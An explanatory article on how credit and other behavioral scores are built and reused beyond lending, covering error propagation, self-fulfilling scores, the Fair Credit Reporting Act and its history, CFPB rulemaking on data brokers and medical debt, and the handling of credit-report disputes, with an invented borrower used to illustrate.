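# How private behavioral scoring spreads to new uses, and which limits have held

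## What a behavioral score is and how it moves to new uses

A behavioral score is a number or rank that a company computes from records of a person's conduct to predict what they will do. The American credit score is the best-known example. It usually runs from 300 to 850, and lenders use it to forecast whether a borrower will fall seriously behind on a debt. Other companies score tenants, bank customers, drivers and job applicants. Scores and the records behind them are seldom used only for the decision they were first meant for. A credit file in the United States now affects the price of car insurance, who gets an apartment and sometimes who gets a job. Governments in the United States, Europe and China have tried several ways to limit this spread, with very uneven results.

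In May 2025 Journey Butler, a 21-year-old who worked for a health insurance company in Tallahassee, Florida, learned that her credit score had dropped 168 points, to 521. According to IBJ's *Millions of Americans hit with bad credit after missed student loan payments*, she had thought that an extension she got after a local natural disaster still covered her student loans. She quickly paid off the $500 balance but heard that her score could take years to recover. She expected renting a new apartment to be next to impossible, and said that getting a job and car insurance, among other things, also depended on her record. Another borrower in the article, Destiny, a 30-year-old in Georgia with a tech job waiting in the Midwest, could not find a property manager there who would accept her after her score fell from the high 700s to the low 400s.

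The Federal Reserve Bank of New York counted 2.2 million student loan borrowers whose credit scores fell by more than 100 points in the first three months of 2025. Many landlords want a score of at least 650 before they will consider an application, Fortune (2026) reported, and delinquent student borrowers' scores fell on average from 680 to 580. *Life after (Soft) Default* (2023) followed people who went 90 days late on a debt and found that their scores were still about 40 points lower five years later.

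### How a company builds a score

The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) describes the standard way to build a credit score. A model builder takes a large sample of credit files as they stood on one date, then looks up what each person did over the next 18 to 24 months. People who fell badly behind are "bads" and the rest are "goods". As a rule of thumb, the sample should include at least 1,500 bads. The builder can construct hundreds of variables from the files, such as the number of late payments or the share of a credit limit in use, and uses statistical tests to select the eight to fifteen that predict best. The builder then gives each variable a weight and tests the finished model on files left out of the sample.

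The usual tool for finding the weights is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Here p is the chance that the person fails to pay, each x is a variable from the file, each w is its weight, and b is a constant. Fitting the model means finding the b and the weights that bring p as close as possible to what the people in the sample later did. The builder then rescales z to make it easier to read, often so that every 20 points double the odds that the person pays.

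In this invented example, x₁ is the number of late payments in the past two years, with a weight of 0.7. The share of the credit limit in use is x₂, with a weight of 2, and the number of years since the person opened a first account is x₃, with a weight of −0.1. The constant is −3. Ana, a hypothetical borrower, has never paid late, uses half her limit and opened her first account four years ago. Her z is −3 + 0 + 1 − 0.4 = −2.4, which gives an 8.3 percent chance of default. If the score is 600 − 28.85z (28.85 is 20 divided by the natural logarithm of 2), Ana gets 669. A single late payment would raise her z to −1.7 and her predicted chance of default to 15.4 percent, and lower her score to 649.

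Real weights are similar. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026) builds a scorecard from 150,000 borrowers' records on the same 20-point scale. A borrower gains 8 points for having no payments 30 to 59 days late, loses 13 for having one, and loses 28 for having two or more, so the first such payment makes a difference of 21 points. For a payment 90 or more days late, the difference is 42 points.

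Scores of this kind do sort borrowers by risk. Fair Isaac, the company behind the widely used FICO score, reports that about 40 percent of new accounts went bad among people who scored below 520, compared with less than 1 percent among people who scored 760 or above. But a score's weights are fitted to one outcome in one population. The Federal Reserve warns that a model built to predict default may be ineffective at predicting anything else, and that a new question generally calls for new data and a new model.

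### One wrong entry in every score

In *The Off-Label Use of Consumer Credit Ratings*, the sociologist Rona-Tas (2017) borrowed a medical term for what happens when companies ignore that warning or work around it. Doctors prescribe a drug off-label when they give it for a condition the regulator has not approved it for. Rona-Tas counts any use of a credit rating as off-label unless it is to judge whether a borrower will repay. Car insurers fit new weights to the old records to predict claims instead of defaults. Many landlords use the credit score unchanged, and employers read the report itself without a formula.

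Rona-Tas argues that off-label use does harm in two ways, and he calls the simpler one error propagation. In his equation, a rating equals the person's recorded characteristics, each multiplied by a weight, plus a prediction error for whatever the model misses. The recorded characteristics are the true ones plus a measurement error. An off-label score has its own weights and prediction error, but it uses the same records, so it includes the same measurement error.

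Suppose Ana's file shows a late payment that belongs to a stranger with a similar name. Her lender sees a score of 649 instead of 669. Her car insurer gives late payments a weight of 0.3, which raises her predicted odds of filing a claim by 35 percent. A landlord who requires a score of 650 turns her down, and an employer who orders her report finds a missed payment in it. The amount of harm varies, but the error always hurts her as long as everyone counts a late payment against her. Better models would not help, because the error is in her file.

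The lender has little reason to care about these errors. Suppose Ben, another invented borrower, paid late but his bank never reported it, so he scores 669 instead of 649. If the lender charges 10 percent at 669 and 14 percent at 649 on loans of $10,000, it collects $1,400 a year from Ana and $1,000 from Ben. With correct files it would collect $1,000 from Ana and $1,400 from Ben, for the same total of $2,400. Rona-Tas calls this the asymmetry of aggregation. Errors cancel out across a lender's many loans, but each borrower is still charged according to the errors in her own file.

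He also says that errors are mostly not random and fall hardest on the young, the poor, minorities and people with little credit history, so they would not fully cancel out. Even then, the lender is fairly safe because it can refit its weights to whatever bias the records contain.

Sharing one file also concentrates errors on fewer people. Suppose one file in twenty contains a serious mistake, about the rate the Federal Trade Commission found in American credit files in 2012. If Ana's lender, insurer and landlord kept separate records with independent mistakes, about one person in seven would have an error in at least one record, but only one in 8,000 would have errors in all three. If all three use the same file, only one person in twenty has an error, but it affects that person's dealings with all three.

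### Scores that worsen the conduct they predict

Rona-Tas's other mechanism, which he calls performativity, doesn't require a mistake. A bad rating brings higher interest, which makes the next payment harder, and the missed payment then confirms the rating. In his equations, a person's current characteristics depend partly on their previous rating and partly on other things, such as housing costs and earnings. Off-label use lets the previous rating affect those other things too, so more of the new rating comes from the old one.

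The figures for Ana's year, again invented, show the size of the difference. The false entry costs her $400 in extra interest. Her insurer charges her $500 more, and the apartment she finds after the refusal costs $600 more. She puts the extra $1,500 on a card that has a $5,000 limit and already carried a $2,500 balance.

| Ana a year later | Late payments on file | Share of limit in use | Predicted chance of default | Score |
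|---|---|---|---|---|
| The false entry never appeared | 0 | 0.50 | 7.6% | 672 |
| Only the lender acted on it | 1 | 0.58 | 16.2% | 647 |
| Lender, insurer and landlord all acted on it | 1 | 0.80 | 23.1% | 635 |
| All acted on it, then the bureau deleted it | 0 | 0.80 | 13.0% | 655 |

After the correction, Ana's score is still 17 points lower than it would have been, and no one can dispute those points because she really does owe more. Rona-Tas points out that a score becomes a better predictor of default when it pushes weak borrowers into default, whereas antibiotics become less effective when they are overused.

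Family may help or a landlord may overlook a low score, and the spiral does end at some point. Rona-Tas also allows that wider penalties could deter people from defaulting, provided they know about them. Deterrence could do little for Butler, who did not realize that she owed a payment. Rona-Tas worries more about what he calls turbo performativity, in which companies feed the results of earlier scores back into new ones. For example, the credit bureau Equifax bought a payroll-data firm in 2007 and later sold a rating that combined income and wealth with credit history. A worker who lost a job offer over a false entry could then also lose points for the resulting low income.

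Evidence for performativity, where a score helps cause the outcome it predicts, has improved since 2017, when Rona-Tas conceded that it was much weaker than the evidence for errors. In *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, Duarte and Fonseca (2026) used a quirk in how scores treat inquiries, the entries that appear when a lender checks a file. Several inquiries within 14 days count as one, so people just inside and just outside the window have much the same credit reports but different scores. One extra counted inquiry lowered scores by five points on average. Default did not change among people with clean records, but it rose by 3.2 percentage points over two years among those who already had serious negative marks. For that second group, at least 13 percent of the link between score and default was self-fulfilling, though most of the link could still be ordinary prediction.

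A study described in Public Citizen's *Study finds credit score changes affect default rate* found a much larger effect. It used a March 2020 regulatory change that moved the scores of similar borrowers on an online lending marketplace. A score one standard deviation higher cut defaults over the following year by 76 percent. Neither figure separates the effect of decisions by insurers, landlords and employers from the effect of more expensive loans, so the argument about off-label use still rests mostly on reasoning like that in Ana's table.

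Machine-learning researchers study the general problem as performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that a forecast can also make itself wrong, for instance when borrowers rearrange their finances to improve their scores. A scorer would want to correct for that, but not necessarily for self-fulfilling defaults. Duarte and Fonseca show that a scorer who wants accurate forecasts would try to limit them, while one who wants to separate defaulters from non-defaulters would not, because the defaults a score causes improve the separation. The Federal Reserve singled out two measures as among the most widely used in the industry, and both assess separation.

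### Why companies reuse scores

The most obvious reason scores spread to new uses is cost. A scoring system is expensive to develop, but running it on a few million people costs a lender little more than running it on a few hundred. Reusing an existing score or report is also cheaper than building a proper one for the new purpose, with new data and new weights. Herrine, in *Credit Reporting's Vicious Cycles*, considers credit reports the cheapest rough background check on the market. He also suspects that the success of scores in lending creates a halo effect, persuading other businesses that a good borrower is a trustworthy person.

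The standard of proof for a new use is also low. Insurers defend their use of credit history by pointing to its correlation with claims, which is enough to set a price even if no one can explain it. Landlords use credit history with less evidence. About 90 percent of them run credit checks, according to *Mission Creep* (Wu and Nelson, 2022), yet no quantitative study shows that credit reports or scores predict a successful tenancy. Wu and Nelson, who work for the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group for low-income consumers, attribute the practice to the credit bureaus' marketing or to untested assumptions.

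Credit bureaus market scores to new kinds of customers, and once a bureau has paid to collect the files, nearly all the revenue from each new kind is profit. Rona-Tas describes TransUnion selling landlords a tenant score that in effect reweights its credit models, and Experian running a rental screening business whose data flow back into its credit reports. Phone companies also have their own score, from a data exchange that works with Equifax. Hardy estimated in *6 Everyday Expenses That Cost More if You Have Bad Credit* (September 2026) that an American has dozens of scores, each for a particular industry.

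### The kinds of limit

Lawmakers and regulators have tried to slow this movement with a handful of tools, and each would change Ana's year differently.

A permissible purpose is a reason, listed in law, for which somebody may supply or obtain a report on a person. A longer list makes the limit weaker. If the list includes insurance, renting and hiring, it doesn't stop Ana's report from being used for any of them.

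A dispute right lets people see their files and requires the agency that keeps them to investigate and correct errors. Because the file is shared, one correction reaches every later score. A correction would have returned Ana's score to 655, but not to 672. A dispute right doesn't help people whose late payments were real. Herrine assumes that reports are perfectly accurate and still finds that they can trap people in debt.

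A data-source limit bars certain kinds of information from a score or a decision. American lenders, for example, may not score applicants on race, religion or marital status. A model that excludes a forbidden variable can still reproduce much of its effect through proxies, which are variables that predict an outcome because they stand in for something else, such as income or race.

A use ban forbids a certain kind of decision-maker from using a score or record, however accurate it is. Rona-Tas wants one for off-label uses of credit ratings. If the ban applied to Ana's insurer and landlord, she would end the year at 647 instead of 635, though she would still have the false entry and the more expensive loan. But where credit history does predict claims, an insurer that cannot use it must spread the cost of those claims over its other customers.

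Consent rules require a company to ask before it looks at a person's data. Ana can say no to the landlord, but then she probably won't get the apartment.

Under licensing, only firms with a government permit may compile the files or sell the scores. This gives the licensing authority some control over a bureau seeking new customers, but very little over a company that scores people from its own records for its own decisions.

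## The credit bureaus and the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970

Companies reused personal files before credit scores existed. In 1899 two brothers in Atlanta founded the Retail Credit Company, the first major credit reporting firm in the United States. According to *The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA)*, a page by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the company bought smaller bureaus, began selling reports to insurers and employers, and eventually became Equifax.

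Insurers and employers wanted to know about more than debts, so Retail Credit's inspectors questioned the neighbors and acquaintances of people who had applied for a policy or a job. In March 1970 the privacy scholar Alan Westin complained in The New York Times that the company's files mixed facts with rumors about people's marriages, childhoods, sex lives and politics. Few of the people in the files knew what was there. *The Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2003), the FTC's testimony to the Senate, states that before Congress acted, bureaus' contracts forbade customers to show a report to the person it described, people who learned of a mistake had no way to challenge it, and no federal law limited who could buy reports.

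Clerks kept paper files on index cards in local offices and updated them irregularly, which limited their use. In the 1960s bureaus began moving their files to computers, and Retail Credit planned to follow. Westin warned that a computer would make access to the files far too easy. According to a Senate committee, the bureaus had files on more than 110 million people and issued 97 million reports in 1967. A House subcommittee that had already fought a plan for a federal data center held hearings on the bureaus in 1968, and Senator William Proxmire introduced a bill the next year. Josh Lauer, in his history *Creditworthy* (2017), calls the reaction a "database panic." In October 1970 President Nixon signed the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the first federal law on how private businesses use personal information.

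### Which files the Act covers

The Act regulates consumer reports, which only a consumer reporting agency can issue. An agency is a firm that regularly assembles or evaluates information on people, for fees or as a cooperative, to supply consumer reports to others. A neighbor who tells an employer that Ana drinks is not an agency, but a company that collects and sells such remarks is one.

The Act defines a consumer report as any communication from an agency that bears on a person's creditworthiness, credit standing, credit capacity, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living. That list covers almost everything, so the definition's purpose requirement matters more. The information must be used, expected to be used, or collected at least in part to help decide whether the person qualifies for personal credit or insurance, a job, or something else on the Act's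 list of purposes.

The Act's definitions of "consumer report" and "consumer reporting agency" depend on each other, which leaves a gap. A company can hold files on millions of people and sell them freely if it does not intend them for the decisions the Act covers, because the files are then not consumer reports and the company is not a reporting agency. Many data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, operate this way.

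### What the list of purposes allows

The statute, reproduced by the FTC's staff in *Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2018), lets an agency supply a consumer report "under the following circumstances and no other." The main circumstances are credit, employment, insurance underwriting, some government licenses and benefits, and a legitimate business need in a transaction the person started. Courts and child support agencies can also get reports. If Ana, the invented borrower with a stranger's late payment in her file, spends a year dealing with lenders, insurers and landlords, the Act applies as follows.

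| Who wants Ana's report | Purpose in the Act | Must they ask her first? | What they owe her if the report counts against her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender she applies to | Credit | No | A notice |
| Car insurer | Underwriting insurance | No | A notice, including when the price goes up |
| Landlord | Business transaction she started | No | A notice |
| Employer | Employment | Yes, in writing | A copy of the report before the decision, then a notice |
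| Shop that wants to mail her a catalog | None | Only her written instructions would allow it | Not applicable |

The last row was a new restriction, because before 1970 a bureau could sell to the shop as well. The other rows permit sales. The Act's opening section gives its aim as "meeting the needs of commerce for consumer credit, personnel, insurance, and other information." Insurers and employers had been Retail Credit's customers for decades, and Congress wrote them into the law. Rona-Tas would call both uses off-label, but the law has explicitly permitted them since 1970.

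Insurers and landlords must certify their purpose to the bureau, but they do not have to show that a credit file predicts claims or unpaid rent. A bureau that finds a new kind of customer only needs to fit it under an existing heading in the list of permitted purposes, and the business-need heading is broad. *Consumer Credit Reporting, Credit Bureaus, Credit Scoring, and Related Policy Issues* (Cooper and Getter, 2020), a report for Congress, describes banks that buy reports from specialist agencies before they open a checking account, and shops that pay for an instant recommendation on whether to accept a check.

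Since 1996 the Act has explicitly required that the person start the transaction. Lawyers still argue over when that happens. A woman who said a solar panel scam had left her with $100,000 in debt asked the Supreme Court to decide whether a company may run a credit report before the potential customer initiates anything. The Court declined to hear her case in June 2026, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Weigh Consumers' Role In Credit Checks*.

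### Accuracy, old entries and notices

A bureau must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy." The FTC points out that this wording allows for the fact that perfect accuracy is impossible. By 2003 each of the three national bureaus was receiving more than two billion items of information a month. The false late payment in Ana's file therefore does not prove the bureau broke the law. She can dispute it, and the bureau then generally has 30 days to investigate.

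Credit bureaus used to keep bad debts on file indefinitely, on index cards. The Act makes them leave bankruptcies out of reports after ten years and most other negative entries after seven, though criminal convictions have no limit. For a debt that goes to a collector, the seven years start 180 days after the person first fell behind, so the entry can last about seven and a half years. This is a data-source limit, so an agency must drop an eight-year-old default even if including it would improve the forecast. But the limits don't apply to reports for loans or life insurance policies of $150,000 or more, or for jobs that pay $75,000 or more. The statute does not adjust those amounts for inflation, so the exceptions cover more people each year.

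Most people learn that a report has hurt them from an adverse action notice. A company that refuses someone or charges them more because of a report must give this notice, naming the agency that supplied the report and explaining the right to get a free copy and dispute its contents. The 1970 law required notices for credit, insurance and some hiring decisions, and amendments in 1996 extended the requirement to bank accounts, apartment rentals and purchases by check. The FTC considers the notice critical to accuracy because the person in the file is the most likely to spot a mistake and the most eager to have it fixed.

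### Trans Union's marketing lists

Trans Union tested the purpose limit hardest, because it had a profitable second use for its credit files in selling marketing lists. The D.C. Circuit ruled on the case in *Trans Union Corporation, Petitioner v. Federal Trade Commission, Respondent* (2001). Lenders sent the company between 1.4 and 1.6 billion records a month, and its database covered 190 million adults. From that database it built a smaller one, MasterFile, of people with recent activity on their accounts. A marketer could order a list of, for example, everyone in one area code who had a mortgage and a credit card with a $10,000 limit. The list contained only names and addresses, but the buyer knew that everyone on it fit the description.

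The FTC filed a complaint in 1992 and ordered Trans Union to stop selling marketing lists in 1994. Two years later, the appeals court agreed that marketing was not a permissible purpose but sent the case back because the FTC had not shown that the lists were consumer reports. Some lists revealed only that a person had a tradeline, an account that a lender reports to the bureau. That left open whether lenders based decisions on that fact alone.

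In a trial that lasted more than a month, people who built and used credit scores testified that scoring models gave points for having a mortgage or a bank card, counted accounts, and used credit limits to calculate how much of their available credit people had used. A bank employee testified that an applicant needed at least one tradeline to be eligible for credit. Because lenders used each of these facts to judge eligibility, Trans Union's lists were consumer reports, and it could not sell them to marketers. The purpose limit therefore protects more of a bureau's data as more variables go into credit scores.

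Trans Union also argued that the order violated its freedom of speech. The court held that lists of interest only to a company and its customers deserve reduced protection and that the government has a substantial interest in the privacy of credit information. It rejected the company's proposal that giving people a chance to opt out would be enough. Trans Union also objected that the Act restricted credit bureaus but not other sellers of consumer data. The court answered that Congress could single out the bureaus because their files were unusually broad and current.

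The FTC announced that Trans Union had to stop the sales by April 23, 2001, about nine years after the complaint. The U.S. Supreme Court (2002) declined to hear an appeal, with Justices Kennedy and O'Connor dissenting. Kennedy later wrote the majority opinion in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), which struck down a Vermont law against selling pharmacy records for drug marketing. Trans Union's argument might therefore do better today.

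The ruling did not restrict one kind of marketing, prescreening, in which a bureau picks out people who meet a lender's criteria and the lender must make each of them a firm offer of credit. The FTC had allowed this since 1973, reasoning that a guaranteed offer made up for a small loss of privacy. In 1996 Congress wrote prescreening into the Act, extended it to insurance and gave people the right to opt out.

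Trigger leads grew out of prescreening. They are alerts that a bureau sells to rival lenders when somebody applies for a mortgage. Applicants complained of a large number of calls, and in 2025 Congress limited the alerts mostly to lenders that the applicant already deals with or has agreed to hear from. Bureaucracy Times' *Mortgage Trigger Leads After HPPA* (2026), a blog post, cites a finding by Congress's auditors that the leads had helped at most 3.5 percent of homebuyers. Bureaus still sell the permitted kind, and the post found no enforcement so far.

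### What a company knows from its own dealings

The Act does not treat a report as a consumer report if it contains only the reporting firm's own transactions or experiences with the person. Without this exemption, lenders, landlords and other furnishers that tell bureaus how their customers pay might themselves count as consumer reporting agencies. Ana's bank can tell a bureau that she overdrew her account without taking on a bureau's duties. The Act's rules begin to apply when the bureau passes the information on.

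The exemption also covers affiliates, which are companies under the same ownership. If Ana's bank belongs to a group with an insurer and a card company, it can give them its record of her overdrafts. The 1996 amendments let affiliates share other information, such as what she wrote on an application, if the group first clearly tells her and gives her a chance to object. Medical information gets stricter treatment. A company that scores its own customers from its own records supplies nothing to a third party, so the Act's rules for agencies mostly don't apply to it.

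Companies got this wider sharing in the same 1996 law that tightened much of the rest of the Act. Complaints had been growing about errors, including mixed files, in which a bureau combined two people's records. The law required furnishers, for the first time, to report accurately and look into disputes. It also created the extra duties that an employer owes Ana, and made it illegal to obtain a report without a permissible purpose. The 1970 Act had mainly restrained those who supplied reports. In return for national standards, Congress barred the states from regulating several subjects, including prescreening, adverse action notices, furnishers' duties and the contents of reports. The bars were due to lapse in part in 2004, but Congress made them permanent in 2003.

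### How scores became standard

In 1970 lenders still made most credit decisions by judgment. A loan officer who did not know an applicant called references and might take days to decide. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 made that judgment riskier for lenders by banning credit discrimination based on sex and marital status. Amendments in 1976 added race, religion, national origin and age, among other grounds, and gave rejected applicants the right to know why they were turned down.

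A scorecard made both duties easier to meet. It applied the same formula to every applicant, and a lender could find the reasons for a denial by checking where the applicant had lost the most points. The Federal Reserve's rules under the law also favored scoring systems that were "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound." A lender with such a system could award points for age, as long as it did not mark down applicants of 62 or over, while a lender that relied on judgment could not score age directly. The law was meant to prevent bias, but it also encouraged lenders to collect more data and rely on formulas.

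In 1989, Fair Isaac introduced a general-purpose score based on credit bureau files, and card companies and car lenders adopted it before mortgage lenders did. In 1995, Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, the two government-sponsored companies that buy a large share of American home loans, told the lenders that supplied them to use FICO scores. Freddie Mac's letter suggested a basic review of the file for applicants with scores above 660, a thorough review for those between 620 and 660, and caution for those below 620. Lenders that hoped to sell loans to the two companies had little choice but to order the score.

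Credit reporting had large benefits. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress in 2003 that without the bureaus' information, lenders would charge more to cover the uncertainty or not lend at all, and that the data kept credit available even to the most marginal borrowers. But the system also gave most adults a familiar three-digit score that insurers and landlords could buy.

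The 1995 choice is only now loosening. In September 2026, Sinnock reported in *Pulte* that the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac was opening VantageScore, a competing score created by the three national bureaus, to all lenders. Bill Pulte, who runs the regulator, called the bureaus "cartel-like" and was considering letting lenders buy two credit reports instead of three. The bureaus' trade group said that they operate legally and that three reports protect the industry. Neither change would limit how anyone else uses a score. Meanwhile the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which took over most of the rule-writing under both Acts in 2011, rolled back its fair-lending rule and in June 2026 dropped, as outdated, its advice on credit programs for underserved communities, according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*.

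### The attempt to cover data brokers

In December 2024 the CFPB proposed to close the gap in the Act's definitions (Kuehn, Nicholls and Sarvadi, 2026, *Fair Credit Reporting Act Regulatory Update—2025*). Data on a person's credit history, credit score, debt payments or income would have counted as a consumer report whatever the buyer wanted it for. Any other data would have counted if a buyer used it to judge someone's eligibility, even if the seller had neither intended nor expected that. Courts have usually looked at the seller's intent, so a broker can protect itself by telling customers not to use its data for hiring or lending.

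Other parts of the proposal dealt with ways around the Trans Union ruling. The judges had noted that the FTC still let bureaus sell names and addresses, which lenders also use, but had left the issue undecided. The CFPB would have treated such identifiers as consumer reports when a bureau had collected them to prepare reports. It would also have barred bureaus from using data they kept in house to send advertisements on a marketer's behalf. Consent would have had to name a particular product or use and would have expired.

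Rohit Chopra, then the CFPB's director, argued that the trade in personal data endangered national security and exposed people to surveillance and criminals. After Chopra left, the agency withdrew the proposal on May 15, 2025. Acting director Russell Vought explained in the CFPB's *Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)* (2025) that the proposal did not match the agency's current reading of the Act or its new policy goals, and that commenters had questioned its legal authority. CDIA (2025), the credit bureaus' trade association, had also argued that the proposal went beyond the plain text of the Act. EPIC (2025) condemned the withdrawal, saying that brokers enable scams and endanger survivors of domestic violence. Senator Gallego's office complained in its *Letter to CFPB Acting Director re Data Broker Rule* (2025) that companies were selling people's locations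 and financial records without their knowledge.

The legal objection is stronger against covering credit data regardless of purpose, because the Act defines a consumer report by its purpose. But the definition includes information that "is used" to decide eligibility, which gives some support to considering a buyer's conduct when deciding whether data is a consumer report. No court ruled on either point.

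Three days before it withdrew the proposal, the CFPB withdrew nearly all its guidance on the Act, including a 2024 circular that applied the Act to scores that rate workers. According to Kuehn and colleagues, the agency cited newer court decisions, privacy work by the FTC and Congress, and critical comments. It also preferred to deal with harm case by case, but in March 2025 it had already dropped such a case against the lease-to-own company Acima, which it had accused of using prescreened lists for marketing instead of firm offers. Withdrawing guidance does not change the statute, and people can still sue under it, but they no longer have the agency's interpretation to support them in court.

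### Medical debt and the states

The CFPB's other big project was a limit on data sources, a rule issued in January 2025 that would have removed most medical debt from credit reports and stopped most lenders from considering it. *The Latest on Keeping Medical Debt Out of Credit Reports*, which the National Consumer Law Center updated in September 2026, makes the case for such a limit. About 15 million people have medical debt on their reports. The bills are often unplanned and frequently wrong because of complications with insurers, and several studies have found that medical debt does little or nothing to predict whether someone will repay a loan. If the studies are right, removing the debts would barely reduce the accuracy of lenders' predictions.

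Two trade associations sued almost immediately over the CFPB's medical debt rule, arguing that the agency had exceeded its powers. Under new leadership, the CFPB stopped defending the rule and joined them in asking a federal court in Texas to cancel it. The court did so in July 2025. The Act allows bureaus to report medical debts in a coded form that hides the provider and the treatment, and it lets lenders use them. The court held that the agency could permit more uses of medical information than the statute did but could not forbid uses that the statute authorized, so the decision did not depend on whether medical debt predicts anything.

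The remaining limits on reporting medical debt are voluntary policies and state laws. The three national bureaus stopped reporting medical debts that are paid, less than a year old or under $500, but they could reverse that decision. Fifteen states ban medical debt from credit reports. The Texas judge remarked that the federal Act would override such laws, though the case did not depend on it. In 2022 the CFPB said that the Act left states room to regulate medical debt, rental information and arrest records. It reversed itself in *Fair Credit Reporting Act Preemption of State Laws* (October 2025), arguing that Congress wanted national standards for credit reporting.

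In 1996 Congress reserved the subject of what credit reports contain to federal law, and the dispute is over how much that covers. The state bans fail if it covers everything in a report, but many could survive if it covers only the matters the federal section deals with, chiefly how old an entry may be. The federal appeals court in Boston preferred the narrower reading in 2022, in a case about a Maine law. The same law center emphasizes that the CFPB's new interpretation, by its own terms, has no direct effect on state laws, and that courts will decide whether those laws stand if someone challenges them (NCLC, 2025).

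## Disputing errors in credit reports and tenant reports

The accuracy duty in the Fair Credit Reporting Act depends heavily on people who find mistakes in their own files and complain. ProPublica (2026) reported that Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, spent nearly a year trying to get her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan removed from her credit file. The loan had lowered her credit score by about 85 points. She disputed it twice with the three national bureaus, and in June 2025 she complained to the CFPB. All three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt as hers. In December she tried again by certified mail, enclosing a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she was not responsible for it. TransUnion replied by postcard that it did not believe the request came from her.

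Sheppard wanted to buy a more accessible home to live in with her disabled father, but could not qualify with that debt on her file. She sued all three bureaus in January 2026. TransUnion settled soon after the article appeared. In a May follow-up, ProPublica (2026) reported that Equifax and Experian were still contesting the case.

### From complaint to outcome

The CFPB's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) against Experian describes how the bureau usually handles disputes. Experian processes more than a million a month, received by mail, by phone and online. If the person has enclosed documents, an agent first decides whether they are conclusive enough to change the file at once, and in a minority of cases the agent changes it. Otherwise Experian fills in a one-page electronic form and sends it to the furnisher through e-OSCAR, an online dispute platform. The form contains the person's identifying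 details, the account as it now appears, and a three-digit code giving the reason for the dispute. It may also include a short explanation and the person's documents.

The furnisher checks the form against its records and returns it with a two-digit code for keeping, changing or deleting the entry. The bureau then sends the person the result in writing. The bureau and the furnisher typically have no other contact about the dispute.

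The first code can therefore affect what the card company checks. Suppose Ana disputes the late payment that belongs to a stranger with a similar name. If the bureau picks the code for an account that isn't hers, the stranger's card company has a reason to compare names and Social Security numbers. If the bureau picks a general code for disputes about an account's status, a clerk may look up the account, see that somebody did pay late, and confirm the entry.

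The CFPB alleges that Experian often picked the wrong code. Experian's website had no option for people who had settled a debt for less than the full amount. They had to choose "Account paid in full," which Experian turned into the general code. When people wrote or phoned, Experian's agents used a specific code for settlements.

Experian also accepted replies that could not be true, according to the CFPB. Some furnishers reported an overdue amount larger than the whole debt, or a first missed payment dated a month after the borrower had paid off the loan. Experian sometimes altered such figures by a preset rule so that they looked consistent, without asking the furnisher. In some of the letters it sent afterward, it told people only that an item "was either updated or deleted." Experian denies the allegations and says it investigates every dispute thoroughly.

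Investigating disputes thoroughly is expensive. ProPublica found that in 2021 TransUnion had 171 workers to respond to disputes covering 38 million items. If each worked 250 eight-hour days, they would have had an average of about half a minute per item. TransUnion says it has since added staff but won't say how many.

Furnishers also have a legal duty to investigate, and some have failed to meet it. In January 2025, Honda's American finance company agreed to pay $10.3 million to customers and a $2.5 million penalty. The CFPB had found that it reported inaccurate information over five years and handled disputes badly, as Kuehn and colleagues describe. Part of the case concerned customers whom Honda had allowed to postpone payments during the pandemic.

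### Mixed and split files

Ana's false entry comes from a mixed file. Furnishers send misspelled names, old addresses and incomplete Social Security numbers, so a bureau's matching software has to accept near matches. If it accepts too many, it combines different people's records in one file. It can also be too strict and create split files, in which one person's accounts are spread over two or more files, for example after a marriage or a typing error. A lender who receives only one of those files may see hardly any credit history.

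When a credit bureau confuses two people, deleting a wrong entry doesn't fix the faulty match that caused it. The other person's card company sends new data every month, and the bureau's software can attach it to the wrong file again. Julie Miller of Oregon spent two years asking Equifax to separate her file from another Julie Miller's. In 2013 a jury awarded her $18.6 million, which a judge later cut to about $1.8 million.

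Missing records can do as much harm as false ones. Kwami Abdul-Bey, an Air Force veteran in Arkansas, told ProPublica that his mortgage disappeared from his credit history after he had paid it for a decade. Several lenders then refused to refinance his home or car because his credit history was too short.

### How many reports are wrong

The best evidence on the accuracy of credit reports comes from a study that Congress ordered and the FTC published in 2012. Maneesha Mithal, an FTC official, told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that the researchers selected people at random and got 1,001 of them to review their credit reports, 2,968 in all, with a trained assistant to look for errors that could affect their credit standing. The assistants encouraged anyone who found an error to dispute it through the ordinary process. The researchers then ordered the reports again and had Fair Isaac recalculate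 the FICO scores of people whose reports had changed.

| Participants who | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found a possible material error and disputed it | 262 | 26% |
| Got at least one report changed | 206 | 21% |
| Had a different credit score as a result | 129 | 13% |
| Moved into a better risk tier, which usually means cheaper loans | about 50 | 5% |

Most of the score changes were small. According to the FTC, about one participant in 20 had a score change of more than 25 points, and one in 250 had a change of more than 100.

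The study counted an error as confirmed whenever the bureau changed the report. That could overstate errors, since a bureau must delete an entry it cannot verify, even a correct one. It could also understate them, since Sheppard's loan, which the bureaus verified each time, would count as accurate.

In a follow-up study published in January 2015, the FTC surveyed 121 participants who had at least one unresolved dispute. Of these, 37 now accepted that the information was right, while 84 still believed that at least some of it was wrong. Half of those 84 planned to drop their disputes. Among the people whose reports had been corrected, the FTC found only two cases in which a deleted entry had come back.

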